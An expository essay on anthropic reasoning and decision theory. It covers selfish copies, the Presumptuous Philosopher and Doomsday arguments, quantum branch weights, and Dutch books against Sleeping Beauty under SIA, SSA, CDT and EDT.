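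One reader objected that an agent doesn't need a detailed description of itself, because it can point to whoever it is, much as a memory address refers to whatever a given computer has stored there. This explains how a person can be selfish without being born with such a description. But it doesn't make selfish values stable, because after the copying each copy points to itself, so the copies disagree about who should have the pleasure.

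An agent that notices the instability could freeze its present values and stay devoted to the individual it now favours, or it could decide that narrowing its concern was a mistake and restore its earlier values. If it restored the values it had before its first observation, it would no longer be selfish. Dai does not know which response is right for humans, and suspects that selfishness raises as many philosophical difficulties as altruism.

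Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, considers the instability a failure of rationality. She compares it to the impatience of someone who prefers a smaller reward today to a larger one tomorrow but would not make the same trade a year in advance. In both cases, versions of one agent want different things, and Kosoy argues that they should negotiate until they act as a single coherent agent. She has also sketched a bargaining process for agents that differ, in which each starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually asks for less, until some group can secure what its members are demanding. She argues that a causal player in Dai's three-player problem could switch to some version of this method without losing anything, because the other two might still cooperate while it defected. The theory is unfinished, and its results depend on how quickly each player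 lowers its demands, which depends partly on the player's prior.

Negotiation does not change the price of the coupon, because identical copies with identical offers have nothing to trade. It matters when one copy can help another by giving something up. Before the copying, the egoist gains from an agreement that whichever copy gets to choose will give the two units away. After the copying, the copy that gets to choose knows which one it is and gains nothing by keeping the agreement if it can break it. In the incubator case, the agents did not exist beforehand, so they could not have made such an agreement.

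## Small universes, large universes and quantum branches

In the incubator, a coin toss determines whether one person exists or two. Physicists face a similar uncertainty about the whole universe, because some of their theories imply far more observers than others. Rules whose answers differ by a factor of two in Beauty's case can differ by a factor of a trillion in this one.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

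Bostrom imagines physicists who have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two. T1 implies that the universe contains 10²⁴ observers, and T2 implies 10³⁶. The evidence so far favours neither, and a simple experiment would settle the question. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA T2's larger population already makes it 10¹² times as likely as T1. If the physicists ran the experiment and the result favoured T1 by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour T2 by a million to one.

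These odds depend on how many observers share the philosopher's evidence, not on how many exist. Armstrong points out that if each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, SIA would treat the theories as equally likely. Suppose Earth lies at the centre of a finite ball of space, and everyone elsewhere can tell that they are not at the centre. SIA then gives even odds, but SSA with all observers in the reference class favours T1 by a trillion to one, because Earth's inhabitants are the same group on both theories and their share of all observers is a trillion times smaller on T2. Either rule can therefore override the physicists' judgement, depending on what the extra observers know about their position.

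In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that SIA is still the better rule and that its defenders should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues instead that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling, so nobody should draw conclusions about physics from them, by SIA or any other rule. It leaves open whether the philosopher could restate the argument without such credences.

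The problem also affects astrobiology, where Earth is the only known planet with life. As an alternative to SIA, Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning, which says that an agent should condition on the fact that someone exists with exactly its memories. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) finds that this approach leads to similarly presumptuous conclusions about life in the universe.

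### Bets on the larger universe

Armstrong asks how the philosopher should bet, and the answer depends on what the philosopher values and on how the bet pays. Suppose that every observer in both universes is a copy of the philosopher, and that each can pay x for a coupon that returns £1 if T2 is true. A total utilitarian values a policy of buying at

1/2 · 10²⁴ · (−x) + 1/2 · 10³⁶ · (1 − x)

This is positive unless x is within about a trillionth of £1. The total utilitarian therefore bets as SIA recommends, without needing a credence of a trillion to one in T2. If T2 is true, 10³⁶ people win their bets, and if T1 is true, only 10²⁴ lose.

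Now suppose that each universe has a single coupon, and the copies split its cost and payoff equally. The number of copies no longer affects the total at stake, so buying is worth 1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 − x), and the highest price worth paying is £1/2. The table also covers the other kinds of agent from the coupon problem.

| What the agent values | Highest price, one coupon per copy | Highest price, one coupon per universe |
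|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, or a cause that receives the money | almost £1 | £1/2 |
| Itself, if physically selfish | almost £1 | £1/2 |
| Average welfare | £1/2 | almost nothing |
| Itself, if psychologically selfish | £1/2 | almost nothing |

When the copies share a coupon, the average utilitarian favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one, because each copy's share of the money is that much larger there.

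Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, which removes the paradox, but this is true only if the selfishness is psychological. A physically selfish philosopher gives no value to worlds in which they never existed, and they are far more likely to exist if T2 is true, so they pay almost £1. For altruists, Armstrong argues that the extreme bet is no stranger than other cases of maximising expected utility with very large numbers.

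Dai's version, which readers debate in *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, makes that harder to accept. Skipping the experiment saves one dollar. But if the physicists skip it, assume T2 and are wrong, a power plant they design will explode and kill someone. Everyone in the philosopher's position faces the same choice, so the policy of skipping saves a trillion dollars if T2 is true for every death it causes if T1 is true. A total utilitarian will skip the experiment unless a life is worth more than a trillion dollars. One reader found this unacceptable, said that only the actual world matters, and inferred that this amounted to rejecting SIA. Dai thinks a strong intuition about either belief or ethics is a reason to reconsider our views about the other, and he has gone back and forth over which to revise.

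The table also assumes that a copy's gain still counts if it exactly repeats another copy's. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, questions this with a version of Sleeping Beauty in which she bets for chocolate. At each waking she can choose to receive a piece if the coin landed heads, or a piece if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it both times is twice as good as eating it once, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If the repetition adds nothing, she cares only about eating it at least once. Choosing heads gives her that with probability 1/2, and choosing the random number gives it with probability

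1/2 · p + 1/2 · [1 − (1 − p)²]

The two are equal when p is about 0.38. In the cosmological bet, an altruist who holds this view and expects the copies to have identical experiences would pay only £1/2, because the extra 10³⁶ copies would add nothing.

### The Doomsday argument

SSA also seems to give people a reason to expect an early end to humanity. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) describes a case in which humanity is equally likely to die out after 100 billion people have lived or to survive until 100 quadrillion have. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. Under SSA, you reason as though you were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives, so your chance of being the 70 billionth is one in 10¹¹ if humanity dies out early and one in 10¹⁷ if it survives. Your evidence therefore favours early extinction by a million to one.

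SIA cancels this by first favouring the larger population by a million to one, so that learning your position restores even odds. Thomas reaches the same result by arguing that objective chances should guide an agent's credences once its evidence picks out a single position in each possible world. You know your position, so you should give early extinction its known chance of 1/2. Someone who did not know their position should therefore have been almost certain of a long future. Thomas isn't troubled by this, because nobody is ever so ignorant of their own situation.

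Thomas accepts a related consequence, though he finds it uncomfortable. Suppose that the larger population consists of a million distant groups, each duplicating the 100 billion people of the smaller one. Even if you knew everything about your surroundings, you could be any of a million people if humanity survives, so you should favour survival by a million to one. Thomas's rule blocks the Doomsday argument, but it gives the same answer as the Presumptuous Philosopher whenever a larger universe contains more duplicates.

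Armstrong again replaces the question about belief with a bet. Event X ensures that humanity survives, and event Y has the same probability p but is unconnected with survival. An agent can have a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. Let Ω be the number of people who ever live if humanity survives, and ω the number if it does not. To someone who cares about average welfare, the coupons are worth

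- X: p · 1/Ω
- Y: p · [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

The Y coupon is worth more because it sometimes pays out in a world with fewer people, where £1 raises the average further. With Thomas's populations and p = 1/2, it is worth about 500,000 times as much as the X coupon. The agent bets as though it feared extinction, but it gives X and Y the same probability throughout. A total utilitarian values both coupons at p.

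A selfish agent who knows that it is the 70 billionth person also values the two coupons equally, because it exists whether or not humanity survives and receives £1 with probability p from either one. Armstrong generally groups psychologically selfish agents with average utilitarians, but here only the average utilitarian behaves as the Doomsday argument suggests. This supports his view that the preference for Y comes from averaging. It doesn't give anyone a new reason to expect extinction, though someone who accepts SSA as a rule for belief will still expect extinction, whatever bets they make.

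The physicist Sean Carroll gives an example that makes SSA look less credible. On one theory, ten trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti, and on another, nobody lives there. If we were equally likely to be any observer, the fact that we are not lizards would count heavily against the first theory, even though nobody has looked at the planet. *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* replies that we identify Tau Ceti by its position relative to us. The first theory therefore implies that the lizards live somewhere other than where we are, so it gives us no reason to expect to be among them. This reply seems to work equally well against a Doomsday argument about how many people will live after the present day. It does not help when the theories give only total populations, as Thomas's do.

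### When the number of observers is infinite

SIA can fail even if every possible universe is finite. One reader of Dai's post imagined an endless list of theories, in which the nth has probability 1/2ⁿ and implies a population of a trillion to the power n. SIA gives each theory half a trillion times as much weight as the one before. The weights add up to infinity, so no rescaling can make them sum to 1. Another reader concluded that every theory on the list must get probability zero.

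SSA can handle this list, because it uses only the share of observers with the agent's evidence, which never exceeds 1. It fails when a single universe contains infinitely many observers, since infinity divided by infinity gives no definite share. The minimal reference class avoids the division, but it would probably prevent an agent from ever learning which infinite universe it lived in. Every possible experience probably happens to someone in such a universe, if only by a freak accident, so no observation could rule any of them out.

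An updateless agent has no credences to rescale, but it still has to add up utilities. Armstrong says that his theory works with infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded or the number of options is finite, but a finite number of options is not enough. Suppose a total utilitarian Beauty can buy the coupon or refuse it, and tails creates infinitely many copies of her. Buying brings a finite loss on heads and an infinite gain on tails, so she will buy at any price below £1. If heads also creates infinitely many copies, the expected value of buying is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

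A bounded utility function avoids this, because no outcome can be worth more than some fixed amount. But it still has to rank infinite outcomes and lotteries over them, which *On infinite ethics* identifies as the hard part. Suppose infinitely many copies gain £1 and infinitely many lose £1. If one counts gains and losses alternately, starting with a gain, the running total never exceeds £1. If one counts two gains for every loss, the total grows without limit, though the world is the same. *PSA*, a LessWrong post, suggests adding with hyperreal numbers, in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, but acknowledges that the order of counting would still affect the answer.

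Matolcsi sets limits differently in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. His agent divides its concern among several ways of weighting worlds and moments, and caps how much utility each can contribute. It might give 2% of its concern to all points in space and time, with later ones counting slightly less. If the agent and others who decide like it filled the universe with joy, they would achieve the full 2%. Discovering that space contains a hundred times as many stars would not raise that limit. This part of the agent's concern depends on the fraction of the universe that goes well, so it gives the agent no reason to bet on T2 just because T2 has more people. The agent has to choose the weightings itself, and different choices can lead to different decisions.

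### What a branch weight measures

In Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with several possible results produces all of them. The universe divides into branches, and each contains a successor of the experimenter who sees one result. Each branch has a weight, equal to the squared size of a quantity called its amplitude, and the weights sum to 1. Under the Born rule, which physicists confirm constantly, experimenters should treat these weights as probabilities. If an electron's spin comes out "up" with weight 0.9 and "down" with weight 0.1, an experimenter should bet at nine to one on "up", even though both results will certainly occur.

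Simply counting the results would give even odds. Defenders of Everett's interpretation therefore need to explain why an agent should use the weights.

Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll treat a weight as a self-locating probability. After the universe divides, but before the experimenter looks at the result, both successors have the same evidence and neither knows which branch it is on. They argue that a successor's credence should not depend on changes in distant parts of the universe that leave it and its equipment as they were. If two branches have equal weight, this principle makes the results equally likely. If "up" has weight 2/3 and "down" 1/3, a distant event could split the "up" branch into two equal parts, giving three branches of equal weight, two of them with "up". The credence in "up" should therefore be 2/3. An agent that spread its credence evenly over its successors would have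 to change its credence in "up" from 1/2 to 2/3 because of an event it knew nothing about.

David Deutsch and David Wallace ask which bets on quantum measurements a rational agent should prefer. They require the agent's preferences to be consistent over time, and they require it to be indifferent between two procedures that deliver the same prizes with the same total weights. A bet on "up" and a bet on "down" are then equally good if the two results have equal weight, and dividing branches extends the argument to unequal weights. Armstrong notes that Wallace's derivation relies on a consistency principle like his own. The indifference requirement is hard to justify. An agent that cared more about branches in which its body was heavier would violate it, and calling that agent irrational seems to assume that branch weight is the only thing that matters.

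Hilary Greaves argues that the experimenter need not be uncertain. Before the measurement, the experimenter knows that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down". Under Greaves's "caring measure", the weight of 0.9 is the share of concern a rational agent should give the successor who sees "up". This explains bets made before the measurement better than Sebens and Carroll's account, in which uncertainty arises only afterwards. But it is not obvious why one successor should matter nine times as much as the other when both are equally real.

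| Account | What a weight of 0.9 is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sebens and Carroll | the credence of someone who has not yet looked | explaining decisions made before the measurement |
| Deutsch and Wallace | a number that rational preferences must follow | the indifference they require may assume the answer |
| Greaves | the share of concern a successor should receive | why equally real people should matter unequally |

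All three lead to the same bets. For an updateless agent, the weights move from the prior into the utility function. A world w that contains branches b has utility

U(w, π) = Σ weight(b) · u(b, π)

A policy therefore has the same ex ante value whether a coin selects one of two possible worlds or splits one world into two branches of equal weight.

The choice matters more for SIA. Suppose we are comparing Everett's theory with one in which each measurement has a single result. If we count an observer on every branch, SIA favours Everett's theory by an enormous factor before anyone does an experiment, as the Presumptuous Philosopher favours T2. If we count observers in proportion to their branch weights, which sum to 1, Everett's theory gets no such advantage.

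### Counterfactual mugging with a quantum coin

If Omega tosses an ordinary coin and asks an agent for $100, the agent can object, as *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* does, that the other world does not exist. The objection fails if Omega uses a quantum coin and Everett is right, because the tails branch is then as real as the heads branch. Someone in the tails branch receives $10,000 if Omega predicts that the agent would pay.

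An evidential agent that cares about all its successors in proportion to their weights will therefore pay, even if it updates. Learning that it is on the heads branch doesn't change what it knows about the contents of the whole universe. With a weight of 1/2 on each branch, it values paying at $4,950, the same as the ex ante advantage with an ordinary coin. An agent that cares only about its own branch will refuse. Because nothing a causal agent does on the heads branch affects the tails branch, it will also refuse, unless it thinks it may be Omega's simulation. An updateless agent with the same values pays with either coin. A quantum coin answers the objection about worlds that don't exist, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to care about other branches or to treat its choice as linked to Omega's prediction there.

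An ordinary coin may be similar to a quantum one. In a large enough universe, some distant duplicate of the agent had the same history up to the toss and saw tails. An agent that cares about that duplicate as much as about itself has a similar reason to pay. But if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, every duplicate faces the same digit, so the other outcome doesn't happen anywhere.

### Preferences over all of mathematics

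Dai's theory can apply to a reality much larger than Everett's. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that a general decision theory should take this as its default setting. An agent would have preferences over all mathematical structures, perhaps as a utility function over sets of statements in a formal set theory. It would then choose the outputs that did most to improve the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about.

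Dai's reasons are that an agent cannot rule out that all these structures exist, and that it may have preferences about them directly, in which case their physical existence is irrelevant. The suggestion makes the theory's unsolved problems as hard as they can be, because the agent must handle uncertainty about every area of mathematics and translate its ordinary values into preferences about abstract structures.

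If every possible world is real, the prior can't express uncertainty about which one is real. Dai (2001) was already considering this in *relevance of the real measure*, which describes two universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1, that have the same history until an experiment gives different results. An agent can bet $10 at even odds on the result that occurs in A. If it weights the universes by their measures, the bet is worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 10 = $8. If it cares equally about what happens in each, the bet is worth nothing, whatever the measures are.

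Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* sets out four interpretations of the weights on worlds:

- Only one world is real, and a weight is a belief about which.
- All worlds are real, and a weight is a belief about which one the agent is in.
- Worlds are real to different degrees, and a weight is a degree of reality, sometimes called "reality fluid".
- All worlds are real, and a weight is how much the agent cares about each.

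All four seem arbitrary, because an agent with no evidence has no basis for choosing the weights. Dai leans towards the care interpretation, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

A reader objected that this permits wishful thinking, because if there is no fact about which world is real, people could choose to care only about worlds in which everything goes well. Dai answered that people already care about the other worlds and want to make them better. They would not choose to ignore those worlds, he said, just as they would not change their utility function to give everything infinite utility. He also asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if he were convinced that all worlds were real. If not, the reader already cared more about worlds that follow simple laws.

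Matolcsi's agent has a further reason to act as if its world were orderly. It bases only about 0.1% of its concern for worlds on their mathematical simplicity, and the rest on other qualities, such as being dramatic. But dramatic worlds would probably not look like ours, and an agent that observes ordinary physics has little idea how to affect them. Matolcsi therefore guesses that only about 1% of the influence of the agent's decisions is on such worlds. As a result, the agent behaves much like someone who believes in simple laws, though Matolcsi admits that the numbers are made up.

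### Weighting observers by simplicity

Others want an objective weighting. The universal distribution gives each computer program a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length, so simple hypotheses get more weight than complicated ones. Its supporters in anthropics weight each observer using the weights of the programs that output exactly what that observer experiences. They usually assume that the shortest such program has one part that generates a universe and another that locates the observer in it.

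Suppose, for simplicity, that the rule for locating observers gives the kth observer in a universe a share 1/[k(k + 1)] of that universe's weight. These shares never add up to more than 1, even with infinitely many observers, so the method works in infinite universes, where SIA fails. It also avoids the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion, because the first 10²⁴ observers have all but about 10⁻²⁴ of the weight and the additional observers on T2 make almost no difference.

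A drawback of this approach is that identical observers get unequal weights. Observer 1 has a share of 1/2 and observer 2 a share of 1/6. If these two are copies in identical rooms and each cares only about itself, each should be 75% confident of being observer 1. Suppose someone offers both of them a bet that pays observer 1 £1 and costs observer 2 £2. Each expects to gain 3/4 · 1 − 1/4 · 2 = £0.25 and accepts, though together they are certain to lose £1. One could read the weights as degrees of concern, but then an agent must care three times as much about one copy as about another because the first is easier to locate. *PSA* lists this as a drawback. The weights also depend on which programming language one uses to measure length.

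### Are frequencies a matter of concern?

The most serious objection to treating all such weights as degrees of concern is that the quantum weights seem to predict what experimenters observe. Suppose an experimenter repeats the electron measurement 100 times. On Everett's view, every possible sequence of results occurs. About 96% of the sequences contain between 40 and 60 "ups", but more than 99% of the weight lies on sequences with 80 or more. When physicists do such experiments, they find roughly 90. This looks like a fact about the world, and how much anyone cares about a branch cannot change the recorded results.

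A defender of the caring measure can reply that every notebook exists, including those that record 50 "ups", and that anyone who asks why they have a notebook with 90 is assuming that some process selected their position at random, which is the point in dispute. But if so, a record of 90 "ups" does not support quantum mechanics over any other theory that produces all the sequences, and physicists lose their reason for accepting the weights.

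Dai gives an example in which remembered frequencies are a bad guide to action. In a simplified version, researchers turn one subject into three copies, secretly labelled A, B and C, and ask each to guess whether it is A. Each copy that guesses correctly gets a cake. The researchers then delete B and C and repeat the procedure with A. The surviving subject remembers having been A every time, yet a policy of guessing "not A" gives cake to twice as many copies as guessing "A". An obvious objection is that the deletions distort the record, since only a third of all the copies that ever guessed were A.

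Matolcsi tries to explain anticipation as a kind of bet. Anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, and being surprised means having spent that time on the wrong possibilities. When a reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* complained that wishing for things does not work, another similarly suggested that this might be how it feels to be an algorithm that cares more about simpler worlds. These replies explain why an agent's expectations would match what it cares about, but not why its records match the Born rule.

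Concern may still have a role if physics supplies the weights within a universe and the agent's values supply them only between universes. *PSA* moves towards this position in reply to a reader's question about a quantum coin, where it describes the result as a combination of reality fluid and a caring measure. The reader found the two levels unsatisfying because the universal distribution needs only one. Given enough observations from our universe, it would learn to predict further observations with the right frequencies without first being given the laws of physics.

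## Guaranteed losses, and whether the earlier viewpoint still binds

An agent that has seen how a coin landed may feel free to ignore the world in which it landed the other way. A common objection to updating on self-locating evidence is that agents who do so can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Theorists disagree about which part of such an agent's reasoning is at fault, and some deny that the loss shows any fault.

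### Bets that lose either way

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. The loss counts against the agent only if she would still accept the bets after learning exactly when and how the bookie will offer them. Christopher Hitchcock gave an example in 2004 that fails this test. On Sunday a bookie sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 on heads. On Monday he sells her a $20 ticket that pays $30 on tails. A thirder considers both prices fair, and she loses $5 however the coin lands. But the bookie is relying on Beauty not knowing that it is Monday. If he sold the second ticket at every waking, she would buy it twice on tails and finish $5 ahead. If she knew that he sold it only on Mondays, she would infer the day from his offer and refuse.

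Hitchcock therefore has the bookie sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he must make the same offer every time they wake. His book against halfers starts with a Sunday bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. The bet at each waking wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If Beauty accepts every bet, she loses $5 on heads (−15 + 10) and $5 on tails (15 − 20). A causal halfer considers each bet exactly fair, so she will take them all for a tiny bonus. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet because she expects to accept it twice on tails, which makes it worth 1/2 · 10 − 1/2 · 20 = −5.

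The philosopher R. A. Briggs published a Dutch book in 2010 that traps the evidential thirder instead. Sunday's bet wins 15 + 2e on heads and loses 15 − e on tails, where e is a very small amount. The bet at each waking loses 20 − e on heads and wins 5 + e on tails. If Beauty accepts every bet, her totals are:

- Heads: (15 + 2e) − (20 − e) = −5 + 3e
- Tails: −(15 − e) + 2 · (5 + e) = −5 + 3e

On Sunday everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the first bet is worth 3e/2 and Beauty accepts it. When she wakes, she values the second bet as follows:

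- EDT with SIA: 1/3 · (−20 + e) + 2/3 · 2 · (5 + e) = 5e/3
- CDT with SIA: 1/3 · (−20 + e) + 2/3 · (5 + e) = −10/3 + e
- EDT with SSA: 1/2 · (−20 + e) + 1/2 · 2 · (5 + e) = −5 + 3e/2

Only the first of these Beauties accepts, and she loses 5 − 3e for certain.

| Combination | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | refuse | refuse |
| EDT with SSA | refuse | refuse |
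| CDT with SSA | accept | refuse |
| EDT with SIA | refuse | accept |

Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from every Dutch book of this kind. Both accept a waking bet only if Σ P(w) · n(w) · x(w) is positive, where x(w) is what the bet pays each time in world w. This sum is the ex ante value of accepting the bet at every waking. If each bet Beauty accepts has a positive ex ante value, so does the whole set, which therefore cannot lose in every world.

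Lewisian halfers face a further Dutch book, which Kai Draper and Joel Pust found in 2008. Suppose the researchers always tell Beauty when it is Monday. A Lewisian halfer then raises her probability of heads to 2/3, so she considers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails fair. If she takes that bet after accepting one on Sunday that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads, she loses $5 either way. Since she makes the second bet only once, switching between CDT and EDT does not help her.

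A causal halfer may be less troubled by Hitchcock's book than this suggests. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, compares it to a prisoner's dilemma between clones. Each clone can open a box, and is better off doing so whatever the other does. But if both open their boxes, each has an even chance of gaining $60 or paying $80, an average loss of $10. If neither does, they lose nothing. Someone who would open the box against a clone already accepts that sensible choices can add up to a bad result.

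### Rooms of three colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* drops this assumption and constructs bets that guarantee a loss for evidential halfers and thirders alike. In this version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. She is offered one bet on Sunday and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

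| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9 twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. The rooms could be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Each sequence has two wakings, exactly one of them in a white room, so all three belief rules give each sequence a probability of 1/3. A causal Beauty values the bet at 2/3 · 9 − 1/3 · 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential Beauty reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one. She values the bet at 2/3 · 18 − 1/3 · 24 = +4 and accepts, although always accepting has an ex ante value of −3.

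Her mistake is that, when she accepts in a white room, she counts what she would win by accepting in a black room but not what she could lose. Accepting in a black room loses money only if the rooms are black then grey, and she ruled out that world when she saw the white walls.

Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about what she does in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, since when we see someone treat a person on their left kindly, we also expect them to be kind to people on their right. One could add a brain scan showing that different parts of Beauty's brain are at work in the two rooms, but one could equally stipulate that the colour makes no difference to her brain. The link between the two choices also does not have to be strong. If accepting in one room raises the probability that she accepts in the other by c, the bet is worth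 6 · (1 + c) − 8, which is positive whenever c exceeds 1/3.

A defender of SSA could instead leave the grey waking out of the reference class. Beauty's credence in a grey Tuesday would then be 1/2, and she would refuse the bet. But the only apparent reason to exclude that waking is that the bookie offers no bet there, and credences should not depend on where bets are offered.

The problem also arises without memory loss. Conitzer describes two women who think the same way and share a bank account. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones, and they lose the same $2. It is less clear whether this makes them irrational, since groups of rational people can do badly. But in the usual examples of such groups, the people want different things.

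### Counting the same evidence twice

An evidential agent can make a similar mistake with an ordinary calculator. In Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts*, an agent thinks a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time outputs "true". Someone offers a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet's expected value is 0.99 − 10 = −$9.01.

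Christiano supposes that the universe is large enough to contain N copies of the agent with calculators, and that the agent cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see the calculator say so, and they win $0.99N between them. If it is false, only 0.01N copies see "true", and they lose $10N. An evidential agent that has updated to 99% therefore values accepting at

0.99 · 0.99N − 0.01 · 10N ≈ $0.88N

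The agent accepts, and would keep accepting until the odds reached about 9,800 to 1, because it counts the calculator's reading twice, once in its credence and again in the number of copies who share its choice. If it leaves its probability at 1/2, the value becomes 1/2 · 0.99N − 1/2 · 10N, which is negative, and it will accept only odds shorter than 99 to 1.

Christiano concludes that an evidential agent should not condition on observations before it calculates expected utility, because the calculation already produces the ordinary odds. The argument depends on impartial values and a large universe, but not on a sleeping drug or variation in the total number of copies. One reader of the post pointed out that the problem also disappears if the copies who read "false" get the matching bet and the agent expects them to answer as it does. Then 99% of copies win $1 and 1% lose $1,000 whether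 or not the statement is true, so the agent refuses. Linking the agent's choice to those of copies with different evidence prevents a loss here, although it causes the loss in Conitzer's rooms.

The error can be much larger if the agent controls how many copies there are. Another reader imagines an agent that wants to give as much as possible to a charity. It can donate $10 or spend the money on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, and it plans to make 1,000 copies of itself if it wins. Under SIA, the agent assigns winning a probability of 10.01/(10.01 + 0.99) = 0.91. EDT then values the ticket at $91, although it brings the charity $1 on average. The same reader later reported that a similar scheme works against EDT with SSA, and credited Vivek Hebbar with combining the ideas behind it.

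Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a prisoner who pays for better news. John's captors toss a coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever the light is red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors erase his memory between rounds.

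If John never pays, SIA gives tails a probability of 0.9 when he sees red. If he always pays, the expected number of red lights is 1.89 on tails and 0.29 on heads, so the probability of tails falls to about 0.87. An evidential John pays to lower this probability, although paying has no effect on the coin. With the minimal reference class, he learns only that he sees red at least once, which has a probability of 0.99 on tails and 0.19 on heads whether he pays or not, so he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein recognise that their objection depends on the belief rule, but take the case to show that agents who follow EDT value good news for its own sake.

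### The case for accepting the bet

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) accepts this arithmetic but denies that it refutes EDT with SIA. The argument depends on whether Beauty can commit herself.

Suppose she can bind herself on Sunday to a policy for Briggs's bets. She has not yet woken in the experiment, so she has nothing to update on. Using a probability of 1/2, she commits to taking Sunday's bet and refusing the other. An updating agent that can make commitments therefore avoids the guaranteed loss.

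Now suppose that she has woken without making a commitment. She thinks tails has a probability of 2/3, and she expects to accept on both days if she accepts today. DiGiovanni sees no reason why she should ignore either fact. The certain loss shows what she should have committed to on Sunday, but she is no longer choosing a policy on Sunday. Ignoring e, her possible totals are:

| Bets accepted | Heads | Tails |
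|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday's only | +15 | −15 |
| All | −5 | −5 |

When she wakes, she has already taken Sunday's bet. Refusing now would leave her $20 better off on heads and $10 worse off on tails than accepting. The loss is certain only in comparison with taking no bets at all, which is no longer an option.

If she foresees on Sunday that she will accept the waking bets, she can turn down Sunday's bet, but she will then lose $20 on heads or win $10 on tails, which is also an average loss of $5. A way to bind herself to refuse the waking bets would help, and she should be willing to pay almost $5 for it.

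One could object that an agent who commits to acting as if it had never updated does not really use its updated beliefs. DiGiovanni answers that EDT ranks only the acts available to the agent, and that a commitment makes some acts unavailable. The agent still uses its beliefs whenever it has a decision to make.

The defence also holds that beliefs about the world should not depend on one's decision theory or altruism. Briggs's Dutch book works only against agents who follow EDT and care about their copies' winnings as much as their own. If it were a reason to reject SIA, someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct would have to adjust the probability of heads to reflect that, and adjust it again if they became less altruistic. DiGiovanni can think of no other subject in which beliefs should depend on such things, and holds that arguments about how likely one was to exist support SIA and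 ordinary SSA. Carlsmith similarly wonders why people would distort their beliefs in order to bet a certain way when they could simply bet that way.

One reader compared using SIA and EDT together to a recipe for purple paint in which red can be added before or after blue, but adding it both times spoils the colour. SIA and EDT each account for the extra waking on tails, so using both gives the wrong odds. DiGiovanni replies that the comparison assumes the two rules have the same purpose. SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about how to choose, so one could have good reasons for each. The reply shows that the combination is coherent, but it doesn't make the lottery buyer's plan any more sensible.

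Dropping SIA does not guarantee good bets either. In DiGiovanni's example, ten people sit in separate cubicles. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each person with a red jacket can accept a bet that wins $(1 + C) on heads and loses $1 on tails. With the minimal reference class, someone who sees a red jacket still gives heads a probability of 1/2. If they also think that the others may decide differently, or care only about their own money, they will accept for quite small values of C, even though accepting has a positive ex ante value only if C is more than 9. This agent gives too little weight to the extra people who lose on tails, whereas an evidential thirder counts them twice.

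### Whether an earlier plan still binds

DiGiovanni's defence conflicts with dynamic consistency, the principle that an agent should be willing to carry out the plan it would have chosen at the start. Philosophers usually distinguish two ways to satisfy this principle. A "sophisticated" agent chooses the best plan among those it predicts it would actually follow. A "resolute" agent carries out its original plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would now choose differently.

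Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* had already defended a related view, that an act can be rational because it expresses a disposition that was rational to have. A resolute Beauty refuses Briggs's waking bet because she remembers the plan she made on Sunday, even if nothing physically prevents her from accepting. But McClennen's theory does not specify how to rank plans, and it applies only to an agent who made one. People in the incubator made no plan, and neither did someone who first hears of counterfactual mugging when Omega asks for $100. An updateless agent follows the best policy in both cases.

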